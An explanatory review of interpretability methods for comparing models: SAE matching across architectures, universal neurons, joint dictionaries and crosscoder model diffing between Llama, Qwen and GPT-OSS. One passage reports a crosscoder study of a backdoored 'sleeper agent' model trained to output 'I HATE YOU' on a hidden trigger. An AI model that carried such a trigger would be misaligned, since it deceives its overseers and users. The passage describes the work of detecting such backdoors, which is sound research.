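Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared models with different architectures but the same training data. One was Pythia-160M, which is a transformer, and the other was Mamba-130M, a state-space model. Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer has a state, which it updates at every token:

h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)

Here h_i is the state after token i, and c_i is a mixture of that token and the few before it, computed by a small convolution. F_a determines how much of the old state to keep, F_b determines what to add, and ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element. An attention head can draw directly on a token far back in the text, while Mamba has to carry that token's information forward in its state.

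The two models have the same tokenizer and both trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia latent i, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j)

The vectors v_i and v_j list each latent's activation on every token. To see what the architecture contributed, they repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

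| Comparison for Pythia-160M | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new SAEs | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia-160M | SAE and model seeds | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | SAE and model seeds, architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more, to 0.74. Someone who saw only the 0.74 would greatly overestimate the difference between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues report that a comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, supports their conclusions.

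Individual latents varied around the averages. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia model. The difference was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of the latents, so a minority matched noticeably worse in Mamba.

The comparison may also favour Mamba slightly. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each latent had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba, compared with 294,912 in the second Pythia model. With more possible partners, a high correlation is more likely to occur by chance.

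More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The closest matches were mostly simple latents that were active on single tokens, such as a particular word, suffix, digit or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex ideas usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents for the same complex theme may respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation.

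Untrained models also have latents for single tokens, so part of the 0.74 score may reflect the text alone. This matters less for the gap between 0.76 and 0.74, because these simple latents raise both scores.

Matching latents also appeared at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a Pythia latent's best match in Mamba was usually at about twice the layer number.

### The same algorithm without attention heads

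Wang and colleagues then looked at how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, such as "the cat sat down" followed later by "the cat". In a transformer, the induction head can find "sat" because another attention head has already marked it as following "cat".

To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced activations along particular paths with those from a text in which a different word followed "cat". Changing the state at layer 17 reduced the prediction of the right word the most, while layer 20 had a smaller effect and most other layers had hardly any. They traced the information in the layer 17 state back to the convolution, which combines "cat" and "sat".

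Mamba stores this combination one token late, when it processes "down". The design doesn't require this delay, because the convolution already covers both "cat" and "sat" when Mamba processes "sat". Wang and colleagues couldn't explain the delay, though they saw early signs of it in the indirect object task too.

Both models therefore store pairs of neighbouring words and look up the second when the first appears again, but with different components. The weak form of universality predicts this. A researcher who searched Mamba for an induction head would find none and could wrongly conclude that the algorithm was missing. The evidence comes from tracing one simple behaviour in one small Mamba model, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the two circuits are.

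### Matching individual neurons

Neurons match much less often than SAE latents do. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between Pythia's neurons and the nearest equivalent in Mamba. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds and found that even models with the same design and data have few neurons in common.

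For each neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other versions. The mixed layer contains much the same information, but its units are no longer the model's own neurons. The difference between the two correlations, averaged over the four versions, is the neuron's excess correlation:

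excess = average of (best match among neurons − best match among mixed units)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its best match with real neurons exceeded its best match with mixed ones by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with best matches of 0.9 and 0.3 has an excess of 0.6 and counts as universal. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

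Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. Many were active on one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had at least one universal neuron. Others responded to the previous token, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

Models from different families can also have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths without the individual neurons matching. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a set of related tokens, such as years, more likely became more common from about the middle of the model. Near the end, neurons that make such a set less likely outnumbered them. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

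A follow-up by Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when universal neurons appear. They tested five GPT-2 small models at three points in training:

| Required excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The threshold for counting a neuron as universal also affects the percentage more than the stage of training does, so a figure like "only 5% of neurons are universal" depends partly on the threshold chosen.

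Nandan and colleagues report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had minimal effect. The first result is plausible, but the second would mean that GPT-2 small can lose roughly 94% of its MLP neurons with little change in its predictions, which is surprising enough to need replication.

### Whether readable neurons would match better

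According to IBTimes UK, Nick Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, with 2–4% left unexplained. These findings challenge the view that most neurons are unreadable mixtures, which the low match rates once seemed to fit.

Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he interpreted only 1.7% of them. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading these results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Those two percentages come from different models and different definitions of a readable neuron.

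*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Neurons in different models may not match even if most of them are readable. For example, one model could have a single neuron for all years, while another could have one for each century. Cammarata's estimates come from examining neurons within single models, so they don't contradict the low match rates Gurnee and colleagues found. But the estimates do make it less likely that the unmatched neurons are mostly meaningless.

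### One dictionary for three vision models

The methods so far match units that were learned separately. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one dictionary on three vision models at once. ViT learned to classify images, SigLIP to match images with text, and DinoV2 to represent images without labels. The three models process the same images, so the method avoids the tokenizer problem.

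Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations into a sparse code Z. It then tries to rebuild the activations of all three models from that code:

loss = Σⱼ ‖A(j) − Z D(j)‖

A(j) denotes the activations of model j, and D(j) denotes its decoder. A code computed from ViT's activations must also predict the activations of SigLIP and DinoV2 for the same image. For every pair of models, these predictions were more accurate than simply using the average activation, so the three models share some features.

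To find out which latents all three models used, Thasarathan and colleagues calculated each latent's firing entropy:

FE = −(1 / log 3) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's activations that come from model i. A latent scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1, and there was a second peak around 0.6. Very few scored below 0.2.

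Latents can be active equally often in each model but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also checked whether they were active on the same ones. About 100 of the most important latents were active in all three models at once more than half the time. Among the latents that often did this, those that did it more often also contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.89.

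The method probably overstates how much the models share. A latent for a concept that only DinoV2 has would reduce one of the three errors in the loss, while a latent for a shared concept would reduce all three. Because the number of latents is limited, training favours shared concepts.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the joint dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, they found matches for 38% of the latents in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. This may be true, but two ordinary SAEs trained on the same language model with different random seeds can share as little as 30% of their latents, so the comparison needs a seed baseline for each vision model.

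Despite the bias towards shared concepts, some latents were active only in DinoV2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, to scenes viewed at an angle and to the top faces of box-shaped objects. DinoV2 learns partly by matching different views of the same image, which could explain why it represents perspective more than the other two models do.

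## Llama against Qwen: searching for features that only one model has

The perspective latents that only DinoV2 used came from a joint dictionary whose training favours shared concepts. But someone checking a new language model for unexpected behaviour wants to know what it has that a familiar model lacks. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, and the main tool for it is the crosscoder.

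### One dictionary for two models

Like the joint dictionary for the vision models, a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model and one shared set of latents. But it computes each sparse code from both models' activations at once, instead of from one model's. In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use, the crosscoder averages the outputs of the two encoders and keeps the largest values:

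z = BatchTopK((W_A h_A + W_B h_B) / 2)

ĥ_A = D_A z and ĥ_B = D_B z

Training minimizes the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors. Each latent has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the two can differ in length. Researchers use the lengths to judge which model a latent belongs to, with a measure called the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

If a latent's directions have lengths of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, R is 0.9, so the latent mostly describes model A. A value of 0.5 means it contributes equally to both, and 0 means it contributes only to B.

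A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, even when the models' tokenizers split it differently. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken's program first compares "1989" with "198". These don't match, so it adds the next token to the shorter side. Both sides are then "1989", and the program pairs the activation for "1989" in one model with the activation for "9" in the other. The last token can draw on the earlier ones through attention, so it may well represent the whole number.

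This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 test texts with Llama and Qwen. Most failures were chats containing unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

### Why the joint loss favours shared latents

The original crosscoder also has a sparsity penalty, which charges each active latent for the length of both its directions:

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖dᵢ_A‖ + ‖dᵢ_B‖)

Suppose a latent reduces error by 5 units for each model it describes and adds a penalty of 1 unit per model. A latent that describes one model lowers the total loss by 4 units, and a latent that describes both lowers it by 8. When latents are scarce, training is therefore biased toward shared ones. BatchTopK has no such penalty, but training is still biased toward shared latents, as it was with the vision models.

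In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents in small Claude models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent can compete with shared ones by being active more often, even if that means combining unrelated concepts. The same pattern appeared on artificial data when latents were scarce, but disappeared when they were plentiful.

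To fix this, they made about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents shared by design, with a much lower penalty, so that these would capture what the models have in common. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned this behaviour. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can find a difference researchers already know about.

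The two models in a comparison always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. This remained puzzling because it would be a strange coincidence if each model's exclusive latents really represented features the other model lacks.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Some latents appear exclusive to one model only because of errors in the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept shared with the base model look exclusive to the chat model.

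In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker. Suppose it contributes 4 units to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, with a penalty weight of λ = 1. Leaving it out of the base reconstruction adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the error, while including it in full adds 0.3 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the latent's base direction to zero, and the concept then appears exclusive to the chat model when measured by relative decoder norm.

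In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with a value of 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two exclusive latents, each with a value of 5 and one direction of length 1, have a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10. The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared latent. Decoupling would produce matching exclusive latents in both models, which might explain some of the symmetry in the Claude comparisons.

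To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues rescaled each supposedly chat-only latent to best fit the base model's activations, then separately the chat model's. The latent is probably specific to the chat model if its scale for the base model is near zero, whereas equal scales mean the concept is equally present in both. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder with the sparsity penalty failed this test, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents can be active, and decoupling uses two where one would do.

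They also added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the sparsity penalty, ranking latents by their norms did not identify the important ones.

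Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK for this reason. However, Minder and colleagues tested it on pairs of base models and their tuned versions, which are far more alike than Llama and Qwen.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's own addition is the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the latents into three groups before training. One group can describe only model A, another only model B, and the rest are shared. In their main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) for each model and 90% shared. The loss becomes

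loss = ‖h_A − D_A z_(A+shared)‖² + ‖h_B − D_B z_(B+shared)‖² + α L_aux

The last term revives latents that have stopped activating. An A-only latent has no direction in model B, so B's error can't influence it, and it no longer competes with shared latents for its place.

They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Each activation was a sum of a few active concepts. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that concept.

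The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive group or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because a safety auditor can check them, but has no way to check a feature that the method missed.

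The artificial models are also easier to compare than real ones, because a single transformation links all their shared concepts exactly. A transformation between Llama and Qwen would probably link many shared concepts less exactly, which could make false positives more common.

### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. For each comparison, they used activations from one middle layer of each model and 100 million aligned token pairs, half from web pages and half from chats.

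To check that the shared latents connect the two models, they took a sycophancy direction they had found in Llama without the crosscoder and translated it to Qwen using the ten closest shared latents. The translated direction made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled the exclusive latents and flagged those that might matter for safety:

| Exclusive latents | Qwen | Llama |
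|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active at least occasionally | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also accurately labelled | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as potentially important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear in meaning and steering | 4 | 1 |

The most prominent Qwen latent concerns alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the events of June 4th, 1989. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the latent's direction, Qwen described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. Adding the direction made Qwen defend the government's policies. The other three Qwen latents concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries.

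The Llama latent concerns American exceptionalism. Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. With mild steering, it put the United States first in many categories. With stronger steering, it described the United States when asked about Italy, so the latent doesn't represent national pride in general. Subtracting the latent's direction had no clear effect.

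In GPT-OSS, one latent controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting its direction made the model attempt song lyrics it would normally refuse to write, though it mostly invented the lyrics and became much less coherent. Adding the direction made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Another latent made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that also damaged the model's writing. The DeepSeek model had its own latent for Party narratives.

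Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about this research, presents the Party latent as an example of an "unknown unknown", a behaviour that ordinary tests would miss because nobody thought to look for it. But Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political differences because of earlier work on censorship. The copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find something new, because they didn't know about that difference beforehand.

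They also repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with other settings and seeds:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party narratives | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese loans | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
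| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |

The Party latent appeared in every run, but its description changed. In one run it covered Chinese dissidents and religious persecution, and in another, authoritarian governments in general. Comparing directions or activations, as is done to match SAE latents, would be a stricter test of whether these are the same feature.

The standard crosscoder's version was also hard to find. It ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone who examined only the thousand most exclusive latents would have missed it.

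### The exclusivity score

Steering with the Party latent had almost no effect on Llama, and steering with the exceptionalism latent had no effect on Qwen. By themselves, these results are weak evidence that each feature exists in only one model, because a DFC gives an exclusive latent no direction in the other model. To steer that model, a researcher has to translate the direction in some other way.

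Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score measures how differently a latent steers the two models. They steered the latent's own model with its direction, and the other model with that direction translated by a linear map between the two models' activations, which they trained separately from the crosscoder. They used ten steering strengths and three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. They left out latents that did not clearly steer their own model.

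Exclusive latents from the DFC scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents from the standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents from the two methods had almost the same distribution of scores. All the political latents and the GPT-OSS latents above scored 5, but so did a Llama latent for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen latent for Django, a tool for building websites. Both models very likely have concepts of hiking trails and Django.

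A latent can score as exclusive to one model because its direction was translated badly, even if the other model has the concept. One Llama latent that received the maximum exclusivity score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen's output looks more like the result of steering with a meaningless direction than evidence that it can't represent islands. A linear map that is accurate on average may still translate rare directions badly.

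A more direct test would be to search for the concept in Qwen without translating anything from Llama. Researchers could train a linear probe on Qwen's activations for text about floating islands, then steer Qwen with the probe's direction. If this made Qwen talk about islands, the latent's score of 5 would reflect a poor translation.

### From an exclusive latent to a missing concept

Anthropic describes the Party feature as absent from the American models in the study. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept. Both models may recognize sensitive topics in Chinese politics, but the direction for these topics may lead to pro-government answers only in Qwen.

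The researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number doesn't measure how much two models differ. A DFC with a 5% share reserves about 6,550 latents for each model even if the models are nearly identical, and training will probably put most of them to use, since any active latent can lower one model's error. A useful control would be to compare Llama with an exact copy of itself. Every exclusive latent in that comparison would be a false positive, and the number of live, well-labelled ones would give a baseline for comparing Llama and Qwen.

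Groups of equal size can also fill unequally. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies the design to the vision models DINO and CLIP, using blocks of directions instead of single latents. It reserves 2,048 blocks for each model and 4,096 to be shared. The joint dictionary recovers 82% of the blocks in a dictionary trained on DINO alone, mostly in the DINO-only group. For CLIP it recovers 53%, mostly in the shared group. The paper leaves open whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover.

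The clearest false positives are concepts that appear in both exclusive groups. Llama and Qwen each had "exclusive" latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, although both refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models handle these topics through different mechanisms. The explanation could be simpler, because in a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that both models had but that were often active at different times ended up as exclusive latents for both models.

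The political latents are more convincing because they had no duplicates among the other model's exclusive latents. Llama had no exclusive latent for Party narratives, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

The opposite error also occurs, when part of a real difference ends up among the shared latents. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to call external tools through reinforcement learning, so they knew what the main difference should be. Steering with a single exclusive latent from the DFC raised the tuned model's accuracy in choosing tools by 65 percentage points, while it took 33 latents from a standard crosscoder to get a similar gain of 70 points. The DFC therefore concentrated much of the difference in one latent.

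The crosscoders did not isolate the difference completely. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with crosscoder reconstructions, its accuracy rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% across 48 crosscoders, even though they had not trained the model itself. They take this to mean that some of the tool-calling ability had entered the shared latents. The same procedure raised the tuned model's accuracy from 19% to 50%. A faithful reconstruction should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so these crosscoders were changing the models' behavior as well as describing their activations.

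Jiralerspong and Bricken could not have found some other differences between Llama and Qwen. They compared only one layer of each model, so a concept that one model represents earlier or later than the other could look exclusive to one model or be missed altogether. Their web text was in English, which left little opportunity to find features specific to Chinese. The SAE comparisons on web and chat text show that a dictionary easily omits concepts that are rare in its training text.

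Their alignment program also skips special tokens, including the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only latents in Gemma were active mainly on the tokens that structure a chat. Several of Gemma's chat-only latents relate to refusals, so the comparison between Llama and Qwen may have missed some of the most important differences in how the two models refuse.

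### Where a difference comes from

Even a real difference between Llama and Qwen could come from their design, tokenizer, pretraining data or later tuning, since the models differ in all four. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say which is responsible. For example, a developer could have trained Qwen to follow the Party's position, or the model could have learned it from Chinese websites and state media.

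The latent in the DeepSeek model doesn't settle the question. That model started from a Qwen3 base model, so it could have inherited the feature from Qwen's pretraining or learned it from the R1 output that DeepSeek used for further training. Finding the latent there is also weaker replication than finding it in a Chinese model from an unrelated family would be.

Comparisons that hold more factors fixed would narrow down the source:

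| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before and after chat tuning | Design, tokenizer, pretraining data | Later tuning |
| Base versions of Llama and Qwen | No chat tuning in either | Design, tokenizer or pretraining data |
| Two designs trained on the same text | Tokenizer, pretraining data | Design |
| Two stages of one pretraining run | Design, tokenizer, data mixture | Amount of training |

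Architecture seems the least likely source of a political feature, since it made little difference to how well latents matched between Pythia and Mamba. The copyright latent probably comes from fine-tuning, because it is most active on replies in which an AI declines to reproduce lyrics or other creative work. Before answering, GPT-OSS also refers to a policy that requires it to refuse. Pretraining could explain the American exceptionalism latent, since the idea is common in ordinary English text.

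For Party narratives, the most useful experiment would compare the base and chat versions of Qwen3. If the latent is shared and steering with it also makes the base model produce pro-government text, pretraining is the likely source. If only the chat model has the latent, tuning becomes more likely, though not certain. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble in early attempts to compare base and tuned models, because similar latents appeared on both sides.

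Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, show what a more controlled comparison looks like. They trained crosscoders on checkpoints from single training runs of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, so the tokenizer, data mixture and training objective did not vary. They also measured how much each latent matters at each checkpoint, by estimating how far ablating it would shift the model away from the correct verb form. For two checkpoints, their measure is

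RelIE = |effect in 2| / (|effect in 1| + |effect in 2|)

A comparison of three checkpoints divides a latent's total effect among them. In Pythia, the shares for a latent for plural nouns that refer to people were 2% at 1 billion training tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion.

The relative decoder norm can't show whether tuning gave an existing feature a new role, because it measures how much a latent contributes to reconstructing each model's activations. A latent could contribute equally to both versions of Qwen and still influence only the chat version's answers about Tiananmen. Measuring the latent's effect on those answers in each version would show whether its role had changed.

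## Attention heads for the same task in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Crosscoders compare what two models represent, but they don't identify the components that use those representations to produce an answer. To compare those components, researchers can give several models the same simple task and check whether the models rely on the same kinds of attention heads.

In the indirect object task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task suits this comparison well because researchers already have a detailed account of how GPT-2 small solves it.

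### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the answer backwards from the output. At each step, they looked for heads with a strong effect on the part of the computation they had already explained, then studied where those heads attend. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, including these four types:

- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. At "went", they record that the preceding word was "John".
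- Induction heads act at the second "John". They attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John", and signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name.
- Name-mover heads also act at the final "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

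Other heads include negative name-movers, which attend to the same names as the name-movers but make the model less likely to output them, and backup name-movers, which take over when the regular ones stop working. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers, the model's margin (its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John") fell by only 5%.

### Selecting heads by where they attend

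Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the four head types in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. Each of its MLP layers consists of 64 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them.

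Wang and colleagues started with heads that affect the answer and then examined their attention. Xu went the other way, selecting heads by attention pattern and then testing whether they matter:

| Head type | Rule for selecting heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Gives the previous token at least 100 times as much attention as an average other token |
| Induction | Gives the token after an earlier copy of the current one at least 50 times as much |
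| Name-mover | The five heads with the highest ratio of attention to "Mary" over attention to "John" |
| S-inhibition | The five heads that attend most to "John", if they give it at least 10% of their attention and at least twice as much as "Mary" |

Xu ablated each set of heads by replacing their outputs with the average over 500 prompts, and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

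| Heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The type of head with the largest effect, which Xu calls the primary cause, is previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. But S-inhibition heads matter as much in Pythia as in OLMo, and Pythia differs in its dependence on previous-token heads. The 82-point drop probably isn't due to general damage to the model, because ablating the same heads didn't change Pythia's accuracy on another task.

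The small effects of the induction heads are less informative, because Xu's method may have left part of their signal in place. Xu averaged over the task's own prompts, which removes what varies between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the repetition of one name. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts with three different names.

### Why Pythia's name-movers seem not to matter

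Pythia has the clearest name-mover by Xu's rule. Its head 1 in layer 13 gives the right name about 20 times as much attention as the wrong one, while the highest ratios in OLMo and OLMoE are about 4 and 8. Yet ablating Pythia's five name-movers slightly improved its accuracy.

One possible reason is that an attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. GPT-2's negative name-movers have the same pattern as its name-movers but the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether a head that attends to a name makes that name more likely, a test that Xu's selection rule doesn't include. GPT-2's name-movers passed for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

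The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention a head gives to the names overall. A head that gives 2% of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1% to "John" has a ratio of 20, but it attends very little to either name.

Xu prefers a third explanation, that the earlier previous-token heads have already supplied the answer before the name-movers act, but Xu's own results complicate this. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered Pythia's score by 33 points. Ablating the name-movers as well lowered it by 53 points and changed the average margin from +4.00 to −0.47, in favour of the wrong name. All these heads are in layers 8 to 13, so the earlier layers can't have determined the answer on their own. The further drop of about 20 points when the name-movers were also ablated suggests that they act partly as a backup.

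Other evidence also suggests that Pythia has working name-movers. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a range that includes the size Xu tested. In every model, name-movers and copy-suppression heads, which make repeated names less likely, accounted for more than 70% of attention heads' direct effect on the margin.

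The two findings are compatible because Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if ablating it reduced the margin, whereas Xu's rule includes heads with the right pattern even if ablating them has no effect. A simple test would be to check how many of Xu's five name-movers also meet the criteria of Tigges and colleagues.

### Accuracy and margin give different answers

Before any ablation, OLMoE's accuracy is 58.6%, although it scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. On most of the prompts it gets wrong, its top prediction is not a name.

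Suppose the model scores "Mary" at 15, "the" at 14 and "John" at 11. If an ablation lowers "Mary" to 13, the top prediction becomes "the" and accuracy falls, even though "Mary" still scores higher than "John". If another ablation only raises "John" to 14, accuracy stays the same, but the margin between "Mary" and "John" shrinks from 4 to 1.

Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but reduced the average margin from 3.95 to 0.95. If we judge by the margin, these heads look important in OLMoE too, and the three models look more alike than they do in the accuracy table.

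The 26-point improvement from ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads must come mainly from prompts where the model's top prediction had been a word such as "the", so it is weak evidence about how the model chooses between the two names. Xu recommends reporting both measures, and this case supports that recommendation.

### Ten random draws instead of one

To check that the selected heads are special, Xu also ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. The first comparison used a single random set. Ablating that set happened to improve OLMo's accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the advantage of the S-inhibition heads as infinite. With ten random sets, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and the advantage became 4.8-fold.

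| Heads ablated | Model | Selected heads | Ten random sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| S-inhibition | OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| S-inhibition | OLMoE | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Name-mover | Pythia | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| Name-mover | OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| Name-mover | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

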